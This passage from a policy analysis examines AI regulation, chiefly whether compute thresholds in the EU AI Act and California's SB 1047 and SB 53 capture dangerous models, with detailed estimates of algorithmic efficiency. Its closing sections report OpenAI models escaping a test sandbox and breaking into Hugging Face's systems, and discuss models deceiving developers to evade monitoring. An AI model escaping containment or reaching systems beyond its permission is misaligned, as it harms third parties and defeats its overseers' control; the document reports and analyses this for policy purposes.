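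The EU had two reasons for the addition. Companies that build on a model need information that only its developer has. Some dangers, such as help with weapons, also come from what the model can do rather than from any one intended purpose. The first reason applies to general-purpose models of every size, so only the second supports a special category for the most capable ones.

The new rules did not replace the old ones. Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, explains that building a general-purpose model into a larger system can also bring that system under the high-risk rules, depending on its purpose. The two sets of rules are not fully integrated. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that it defines that term only for AI systems.

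### What rules on uses leave out

In the United States, IBM and Nvidia suggested leaving AI to the existing regulator of each industry, so that aviation officials would oversee AI in aviation and medical officials AI in medicine. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) replied that this would not address misuse across many fields, very rapid progress, or systems that evade human control. No industry regulator, for example, is responsible for a private person who is trying to make a virus.

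Criminal law already forbids making a biological weapon, with or without AI, so another rule against that use would add little. Perault's comparison with murder assumes that the police can usually find the murderer and that the prospect of being caught deters others. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported SB 1047, objected after the veto that governments cannot enforce limits on use against users, let alone against the AI systems themselves. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, reach a similar conclusion about foreign adversaries and anonymous criminals. They note that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, and punishment in these cases is uncertain.

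How much this matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and much of the dispute over whether to regulate uses or models is about that probability. Ng illustrated one way to estimate the risk that AI will cause human extinction within a century. He multiplied a 0.1% chance that a leading system goes rogue, a 1% chance that other systems fail to stop it, and a 1% chance that it gains the means to kill everyone. The result is one in 10 million. Someone who guessed 5%, 50% and 10% would get one in 400. Ng also thought that making a bioweapon would remain hard even with AI's help. Anyone who shares Ng's estimates can reasonably be content to punish harmful uses afterwards.

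Wang and colleagues would make an exception and accept a rule based on technical features if rules on uses are impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the rule does more good than harm. They discuss catastrophic risk, including engineered pandemics, as a possible example. A frontier AI law limited to those dangers could meet their conditions, although a compute threshold would still have to be better than the alternatives.

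Rules on uses also come too late for harms that arise before release, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control during internal testing. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training began, to protect the model against theft and to be able to shut it down. A legislature could also regulate a company's internal use of AI, but that would not help with theft, which can happen while the developer is not using the model.

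Regulating the developer can also be cheaper. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that applications can inherit flaws from the model they are built on. Suppose 300 companies build products on one model, and each spends $40,000 looking for the same security flaw. Together they spend $12 million, while the developer might find and fix it for $1 million. A principle in tort law assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which here would be the developer. The same principle puts other duties on the user, since a hospital is better placed than the developer to notice when a model gives patients bad advice.

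Rules for developers, however, are less precise than rules on uses. A developer that removes a model's knowledge of virology to hinder terrorists also makes it less useful for vaccine research, whereas a rule on uses can distinguish between terrorism and research.

Legislatures can regulate both models and their uses. The International Center for Law & Economics found that most state AI bills do not regulate how developers build their systems, so frontier laws are the exception. Maldonado wants to keep the two kinds of law separate, with rules on use covering discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data.

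Even a16z has moved some way toward regulating models. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still begins with punishing harmful uses, but it also proposes that developers publish basic facts about their models and that a federal office test models for abilities such as helping with weapons or evading human control. It would exempt "less powerful models" from the disclosure duty without defining them. Congress would have to define the term, which would again require choosing between compute, capability and some other measure.

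### Why Newsom signed SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It had the same author and the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the vetoed bill, but the duties had changed much more than the scope.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Type of model | Any AI model | Foundation models only |
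| Size condition | Training cost above $100 million | None for basic duties; annual revenue above $500 million for most others |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No equivalent ban |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required every year | Optional |
| Duties for operators of large computing clusters | Yes | No |

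SB 53 is broader in one respect than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 53 has no cost condition, so its basic duties apply to the $84 million model that SB 1047 would not have covered.

Newsom did not explain why he now accepted the threshold. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) credited the California Report with showing how to balance innovation and safety, but did not mention training compute. Neither did the announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Fortune (2024) had listed one of the California Report's three leaders, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, among SB 1047's critics. In the announcement, all three leaders said the new law moved toward their report's principles of transparency and "trust but verify".

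Newsom most likely signed SB 53 because its duties are lighter. He had objected to strict standards for large models that perform basic functions, and that objection is much weaker against a law that mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. The veto of SB 1047 is therefore weak evidence that he opposed compute thresholds themselves, and better evidence that he opposed attaching heavy duties to them. His other objection, about small specialized models, applies equally to both bills.

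## Whether training compute still predicts capability

A compute threshold identifies the right models only if training compute predicts what a model can do. Researchers have good evidence that it does among models released at about the same time, and that a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. People often confuse these two findings in public arguments about thresholds.

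### From prediction error to abilities and risk

In its simplest form, the scaling law that relates a model's loss, or prediction error, to its training compute is a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log(loss) = a − b × log(compute)

The constant b determines how quickly the error shrinks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a value of 0.093 from training small language models of a modern design. At that value, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the error that training can remove. Some error always remains, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The paper also cites an earlier result of 0.154, or about 30%, which came from different text and a different way of dividing it into tokens. Scaling laws are very regular within one set of experiments, but each describes one kind of model trained on one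 kind of data.

Researchers usually study the next step, from error to abilities, by comparing compute directly with benchmark scores. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its results imply that ten times as much compute would typically raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, or from 90% to about 95%.

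Because a single test can mislead, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and places 179 models on it. Capability on this scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. If a developer's methods stay the same, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points, a little more than a third of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.

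Compute is therefore a fairly good guide to general ability, but a worse one to the particular skills that legislatures worry about. Ho and colleagues found that some of Anthropic's Claude models did better at fixing software than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

The step from ability to risk is the weakest, and neither of these studies measures it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives the example of two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike. Hooker accepts that some harms grow with model size, such as leaking private information from training data, but these harms appear in models far below either legal threshold.

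### The 2024 critique

Hooker's essay was the most prominent early attack on compute thresholds. Hooker called the thresholds governments had written "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker was then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models and has an interest in which models the law covers. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers, draws heavily on the essay, so the two are not independent.

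Both works cite small models that outperformed much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Cohere's own Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

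These examples are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they compare parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of training text. By the standard formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while one with 176 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens takes only 3.9 × 10^23. The model with fewer parameters therefore used more training compute, which is the measure the law uses. The better-performing models were also newer, so they benefited from better methods.

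Hooker's explanation for the trend has held up better than the examples. Developers had learned to remove duplicate and useless text from their training data, to train small models on the outputs of large ones, and to let models use tools and search for information. These techniques add little or nothing to the operation count, and some reduce it. Hooker concluded that a fixed threshold would inevitably go out of date, and proposed one that changes each year with the distribution of new models, and an index that combines several measures of risk.

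Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but neglected the thresholds' role as a first filter. But even a first filter fails if dangerous models come to need much less compute than the threshold. Cohere added that thresholds could encourage developers to manage how much compute they use instead of managing risk.

### Same date, different years

"Compute predicts capability" can mean that, among models from the same time, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. It can also mean that a given amount of compute produces the same capability in any year. A frontier-relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run, depends only on the first claim. A fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations also depends on the second if it is meant to mark a level of danger.

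Mertens and colleagues divided each model's score into parts due to its compute, to methods the whole field had adopted, to its developer's own methods, and to everything else. For the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. From the first top-scoring model in their data, Llama 2 70B, to the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. That growth alone was enough to explain the rise in the top score from 30% to 85%. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate, but compute remained the main cause of progress when they excluded such estimates.

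Over the same period, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell sharply. Among major developers, the compute used to train the smallest model that could score 15% on the test fell from about 10^23.1 operations to 10^21.4, a factor of 50. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. The best models led mainly because they were very large, but an ordinary level of ability came to require far less compute.

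Even among models released at the same time, compute predicts capability only loosely. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores. Among major developers' models, after allowing for developer and release period, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to reach the same score. An efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations could therefore match an inefficient one from the same company trained with 10^26. Compute also made less difference among larger models. A tenfold increase would raise a major developer's model from a score of 50% to about 75% if it was in the smaller half of the sample, but only to about 61% if it was in the larger half, where legal thresholds lie.

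A more serious limitation for a reader in late 2026 is that the study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody had adequate data on how much compute they use to do this. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their study a year later was a reasoning model. When Mertens and colleagues tried adding ten reasoning models, compute was still the largest cause of progress at the frontier, but it accounted for less of that progress.

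### How quickly the required compute falls

Researchers express algorithmic efficiency as a yearly factor. If efficiency triples each year, a developer needs a third as much compute after one year to reach the same capability, a ninth after two years and a twenty-seventh after three:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 figure about three years ago. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by two-thirds every year since, a model trained today with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would be about as capable as a 10^26 model would have been then, but it would be below both the American and EU thresholds. A threshold would have to fall at the same rate to keep marking the same capability. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, adds that regulators cannot keep lowering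 it forever. Counting compute would no longer help if a single consumer graphics chip were one day enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Estimates of the real rate differ greatly. The simplest method is to pick a capability level, find the successive models that reached it with less compute than any before, and draw a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, repeats this for many levels and averages the results, using weights chosen by judgment.

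Ho and colleagues used a statistical model instead:

C = k × ln(F) + b

A model's capability, C, can be related to its training compute, F, by the equation C = k ln(F) + b, where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from families of Meta's Llama models that differed in size but not in method, and the estimate of how fast b rose comes from leading models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This factor depends heavily on k. It is 5 when k is estimated from the original Llama family, 4 from Llama 2, and 20 from Llama 3.1.

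Gundlach's 2026 article *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* studies a public contest to train a very small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Contestants must use the same data and roughly the same model size, so the results mostly reflect better algorithms.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 survey of this research for Epoch AI, gives Ho's own best guess as 10× a year, counting all forms of training. Ho also led two of the surveyed studies, the Rosetta Stone paper and the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The last column below compounds each yearly factor over three years.

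| Source | Method | Yearly factor | Range given | Compute matching 10^26 FLOP three years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Contest with fixed data and a small model | 1.6 | None | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models, extrapolated | 2.1 | None | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model of pre-training | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
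| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | Judgment from earlier studies | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, overall guess as Epoch AI reports it | Lines through record-setting models | 20 | 2 to 200 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Even by the slowest central estimate, a model needs only about a quarter of the compute to reach the same capability three years later. But the ranges around the estimates are too wide for a legislature to write a yearly reduction in the threshold into law with any confidence.

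The highest figures are also hard to believe over long periods. At MIRI's headline rate of 60× a year, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model three years later with less than 5 × 10^20 FLOP. By one estimate, that is about a quarter of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. Ho sees a similar problem with the 10× guess, which implies a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though the two models have much in common.

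### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from a shortage of data. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that one comparison over a year would give an efficiency improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times. Ho calls the evidence as a whole "pretty shoddy" but thinks a rate of several times a year is still likely, because different methods give results consistent with it.

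Agreement between estimates can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known figures for algorithmic progress, all 3× to 4× a year. One comes from Epoch AI's research on training, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the falling price of using models. Only the first measures how much less compute developers need for training.

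The statistical studies also have to make false assumptions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* treated all developers as equally efficient at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could have inflated the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Benchmarks add another bias, because developers can train a model to do well on a test without improving it as much at other tasks.

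Gundlach and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that an improvement may help large models much more than small ones. The 2024 paper estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for those gains by removing improvements from a small transformer, the design behind modern language models, and retraining it. All the changes they tested together accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

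Researchers found the larger gains by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 6 times at 10^15 operations to about 26 times at 3 × 10^16. When they extended the trend to the scale of notable 2023 models, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times, mostly from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that this can mislead researchers, because an old invention's advantage over what it replaced keeps growing as developers use more compute, which looks like a steady supply of new inventions.

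The measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of growing mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers of the same size stays at a factor of two. For a legal threshold, the sensible starting point is the methods in use when the legislature chose the number. Developers had already abandoned LSTMs by 2023, so gains from that change should not count toward lowering a threshold set that year.

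Their result should be treated with caution because they extrapolated it across several orders of magnitude and left out most improvements in data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues that these improvements matter most. He notes that two data-labelling companies each earn around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he can tell. Gundlach's contest supports a more moderate view. Adding a rough allowance for better data, and better use of it, raises the estimate from 1.6× to about 2.2× a year. Better data makes a model more capable without adding operations, so a compute threshold does not capture this gain.

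### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning, undermined Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training compute. Epoch AI's survey cites an estimate that early reasoning training improved results on science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

Adding the later training to the total, as the laws in California and the EU do, only partly solves this problem. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses another 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The legal total is 5.5 × 10^25, below the American threshold. If the reinforcement learning improves performance on such tests as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, the model will perform like one pre-trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold.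 An operation spent on reinforcement learning can add much more capability than one spent on pre-training, but the laws count them equally. Regulators can't easily work out how to weight them differently, because developers publish so little about reinforcement learning.

The effect is visible among OpenAI's own models. GPT-4.5, which does not use long reasoning, scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of around 4 × 10^27 operations for its training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released five months earlier, scores 2.16 at its high setting. Ho and colleagues also found that frontier capability rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Reasoning models probably explain much of this acceleration but not all of it, since it began several months before the first of them appeared. The method is also prone to false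 positives, finding an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

The capability of reasoning models also depends on inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^17 to write a million. A user who pays for more tokens may get a much better answer, even though the model's training compute hasn't changed. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it.

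Inference can replace training only up to a point. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much inference compute might be unable to benefit from most of it, because performance levels off until researchers find better ways to use it. Some newer systems, however, have kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Either way, counting inference toward a legal threshold would be awkward, because whether the law covered a model would depend on how someone used it. A developer cannot know that before release, and one user might use a thousand times as much inference compute as another.

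Distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, also weakens the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI's survey describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. If a similar ratio held for a frontier model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a developer could make a nearly equal copy with 6 × 10^24. The ratio may not hold, because BERT was tiny by today's standards. The low figure also leaves out the compute used to train the original model. Distillation therefore mainly helps smaller models catch up, and does little to help a leading developer reach abilities that no existing model has.

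### Whether the largest runs stay ahead

Defenders of compute thresholds have a good reply to much of this evidence. The largest developers can use better methods too, so the largest runs also become more capable. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out the argument. Falling costs let more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect), but the same improvements also let each developer achieve more with a given budget (the performance effect). If everyone has the same methods, the biggest spenders stay ahead and are the first to encounter new dangers.

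According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has improved by roughly two to six times a year. Suppose the leading developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, its runs then grow fivefold a year, and efficiency triples each year. After three years, its newest model takes 1.25 × 10^28 operations, about 3,400 times the 3.7 × 10^24 a follower needs to match the leader's original model. The leader would be far ahead, but the follower's model could still do everything that original model could.

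It is less clear whether large developers benefit more than small ones from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that they do, because the most important improvements work best at scale. Mertens and colleagues found the greatest efficiency gains among small models, but their direct test of whether makers of smaller models are more efficient was not statistically significant. Gundlach and colleagues tested model designs in controlled experiments, while Mertens and colleagues compared finished models, whose makers may also have had better data or a larger model to learn from. Developers that follow the leaders have access to all of these, so the comparison of finished models is the better guide to the models a law will apply to.

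The reply also depends on the most capable model usually being the one with the most training compute. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the lead even though one used a fifth of the other's training compute. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely reason. If that continues, a new danger could first appear in a model that is not among those with the most training compute. That model would probably still come from a company with a lot of compute, which the company might be using for experiments, data generation and inference.

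The reply is weakest for dangers that require only a certain level of skill, such as help with making a pathogen, because a follower's model does not become safer when the leader's improves. Pilz and colleagues accept that dangerous capabilities will spread, and warn that biotechnology may greatly favor the attacker even when defenders have stronger models. If a leading developer publishes its model's parameters, the capabilities spread at once because others no longer need to train an equivalent. Pilz and colleagues say that overseeing the largest users of compute helps address the most severe risks "at least for a time". If efficiency triples each year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would catch up with the leader's old model in a little over four years. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, it would take two years.

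## What the fixed thresholds have caught and missed

The EU's 10^25 threshold has applied since August 2025 and California's 10^26 threshold since January 2026. By the end of 2026, at least in California, there was better evidence that the threshold covered too few models than that it covered too many. Forecasters had mostly worried that fixed thresholds would come to cover too many.

### Counting the models above the thresholds

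*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. The forecast uses the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. It excludes 2024 because the database was probably still missing some of that year's models.

Kumar and Manning began by projecting the total computation available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. That figure is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, weighted by judgment. They then assigned a share of the total to training models for release: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this share among training runs of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, which took 5 ×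 10^25 FLOP. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions to produce a median and a 90% interval for each year.

| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 14 (7 to 25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 15 (6 to 29) |
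| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 16 (7 to 31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 15 (7 to 35) |

The last column forecasts the number of models each year that would exceed a frontier-relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run. Its figures are much lower than those in the other two columns partly because they are yearly counts, while the others are running totals. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives roughly 17 new models above the fixed American threshold of 10^26 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. The fixed threshold would therefore add about as many models as the frontier-relative one in 2026, and about twice as many in 2028.

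The steady median of 14 to 16 also follows largely from the assumptions. Let s be the largest run's share of the year's training compute, and let a be the average size of the models within a factor of ten of it, as a fraction of the largest. If those models take 90% of the compute, their number is:

N = 0.9 ÷ (s × a)

The size of the largest run does not appear in the formula, so growth in compute alone cannot change N. With s at 0.16, near the middle of the range Kumar and Manning use, and a at 0.4, N is about 14. N would rise if many more companies began training models close to the largest size, because s would fall. The actual numbers for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, which is somewhat reassuring because they show no clear trend.

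Kumar and Manning tested their method on those same four years, and every real count fell inside the 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from the same period. They acknowledge other limits. Some of their assumptions rest on only about six yearly figures. The database includes only models that meet a test of importance, such as a training cost above $1 million, so the medians are probably too low. The law may also cover companies that modify other developers' models, which they did not count. But some models they did count would fall outside the law, such as Chinese models not offered in Europe or the United States.

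Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP "by 2026" and more than 200 by 2030. The first projection is close to Kumar and Manning's figure of 7 if "by 2026" means the start of the year, but less than half their median of 24 if it means the end.

Counts of models above the thresholds are incomplete. According to Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI knew of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 in April 2025, and two above 10^26. That October, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts still put only a few models above 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025. Yet an explainer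 on SB 53 from Brookings, a Washington think tank, says that no current model meets the law's 10^26 threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The gap cannot be that large, because Llama 3.1 405B had already reached more than a third of the threshold in 2024.

Mistakes like this are easy to make because most of the figures are estimates. Epoch AI marks many entries on its list of models above 10^25 FLOP as low-precision. It used benchmark scores to estimate that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This method assumes that a developer is about as efficient as its competitors, so it overestimates compute for developers that get unusually good results from small training runs.

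A high count does not prove that a threshold covers too many models. If all 81 models could help a novice make a pathogen, a law about catastrophic risk should cover all 81. The forecasts are better evidence about workload, but they are still limited because they count models rather than companies, and a company with six covered models may need only one safety framework. The counts do create a problem for SB 53's other aim of following the most advanced systems, because by 2028 most of the models above 10^26 would be well behind the leaders.

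### Frontier models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). These included some that had advanced the frontier, and some had used far less compute than the threshold. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

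This is much more direct evidence of under-inclusion than any estimate of algorithmic efficiency. Companies usually keep these figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors. The disclosure makes Anthropic look good, since it implies that the company gets more out of each operation than its rivals do. But it also makes closer regulation of Anthropic's own models more likely, so self-interest is a weak reason to doubt it.

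As reported, the statement leaves out the models' names, the total for each, and the counting method. The method could determine whether SB 53 covers a model. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 3 × 10^25 to adjust the model during reinforcement learning, and 4 × 10^25 to generate the attempts it learns from. The total is 9 × 10^25 without the attempts and 1.3 × 10^26 with them, so the model is covered only if they are counted. If Anthropic trained some models partly on the outputs of a larger one, its count might also leave out the compute used to produce those outputs. A broader count could therefore put some of the models above the threshold, though this is less likely for those far below it.

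Anthropic may still be a "frontier developer" under SB 53, because one model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or one such run in progress, is enough to qualify. But most of the duties attach to particular models. A large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys one. Developers must report serious incidents involving their frontier models but, according to the text of the law in AGORA, are "encouraged, but not required" to report those involving their other foundation models. Even if a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP were the best in the world, none of these three duties would apply to it. Anthropic might apply its framework to that model anyway, but California could not require it to.

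Singer and Phillips-Robins had already given a different example of under-inclusion in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models. Poor safeguards matter less if a model cannot do anything catastrophic, so DeepSeek's models are weaker evidence against the threshold than a frontier Claude model is.

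Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, but acknowledges that Anthropic does not know what its competitors' training runs involve.

Anthropic's proposal would lower the threshold only for large developers, so a startup would still be exempt until it reached 10^26 operations. This deals with one common objection to a lower threshold, because many startups could afford a run of 10^25, which cost about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Kumar and Manning's median projections put 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026 and 24 above 10^26. The proposal would cover fewer than 77 because it leaves out smaller developers' models below 10^26.

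The new threshold would also go out of date. A tenfold reduction makes up for about two years of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, or one year at Ho's best guess of 10× a year. McCandlish does not present the lower figure as a complete answer, and wants policy to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

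### Why SB 53 did not reach the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Loss of control is one of the dangers California's SB 53 was written to address, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not think the incident met the law's reporting threshold.

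SB 53 requires a report only if the company is a frontier developer, the incident involves one of its frontier models, and the event is a "critical safety incident". OpenAI almost certainly meets the first condition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* identifies the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. An unreleased model can still be a frontier model, because the definition depends only on training. But the second condition remains uncertain, because without OpenAI's figures, outsiders cannot tell whether either model was trained using more than 10^26 operations.

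On the third condition, the statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | How the July intrusion compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No reported harm near the required scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
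| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The law's exclusion for evaluations may not cover the one OpenAI was running, although KQED reports that it expressly does. The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. By KQED's account, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and nobody had told the models to leave the test environment.

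The intrusion would still be hard to fit into the fourth category. The state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, not merely that they got past its defenses, and that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Both points are debatable, and the developer is the first to decide whether the incident must be reported.

The definition of a reportable incident was therefore enough to exclude the intrusion from the reporting duty, however much compute the models had used. According to IT之家, McCandlish instead attributed the gap to reliance on the 10^26 threshold. That cannot be the whole explanation, and Anthropic has no access to OpenAI's training figures, but the threshold may have been a second obstacle. The next table gives the result for each possible repair, leaving out the debatable fourth category.

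| Change to SB 53 | Report required if the models took more than 10^26 operations? | Report required if they took between 10^25 and 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Lower the threshold to 10^25 | No | No |
| Make every loss of control reportable | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

The narrow incident definition came out of the negotiations over the bill. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in 2025 that it set a much higher bar than earlier drafts, and warned that governments might learn less as a result. Pho reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, has since said that leaving out incidents like this one was a mistake.

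California has focused on fixing the incident definition. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as described in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies made their recommendations on November 18. Companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

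OpenAI wants a similar change, although it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could defeat another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, even if nobody is injured. But the proposal still refers to "frontier models", so it would keep the compute threshold.

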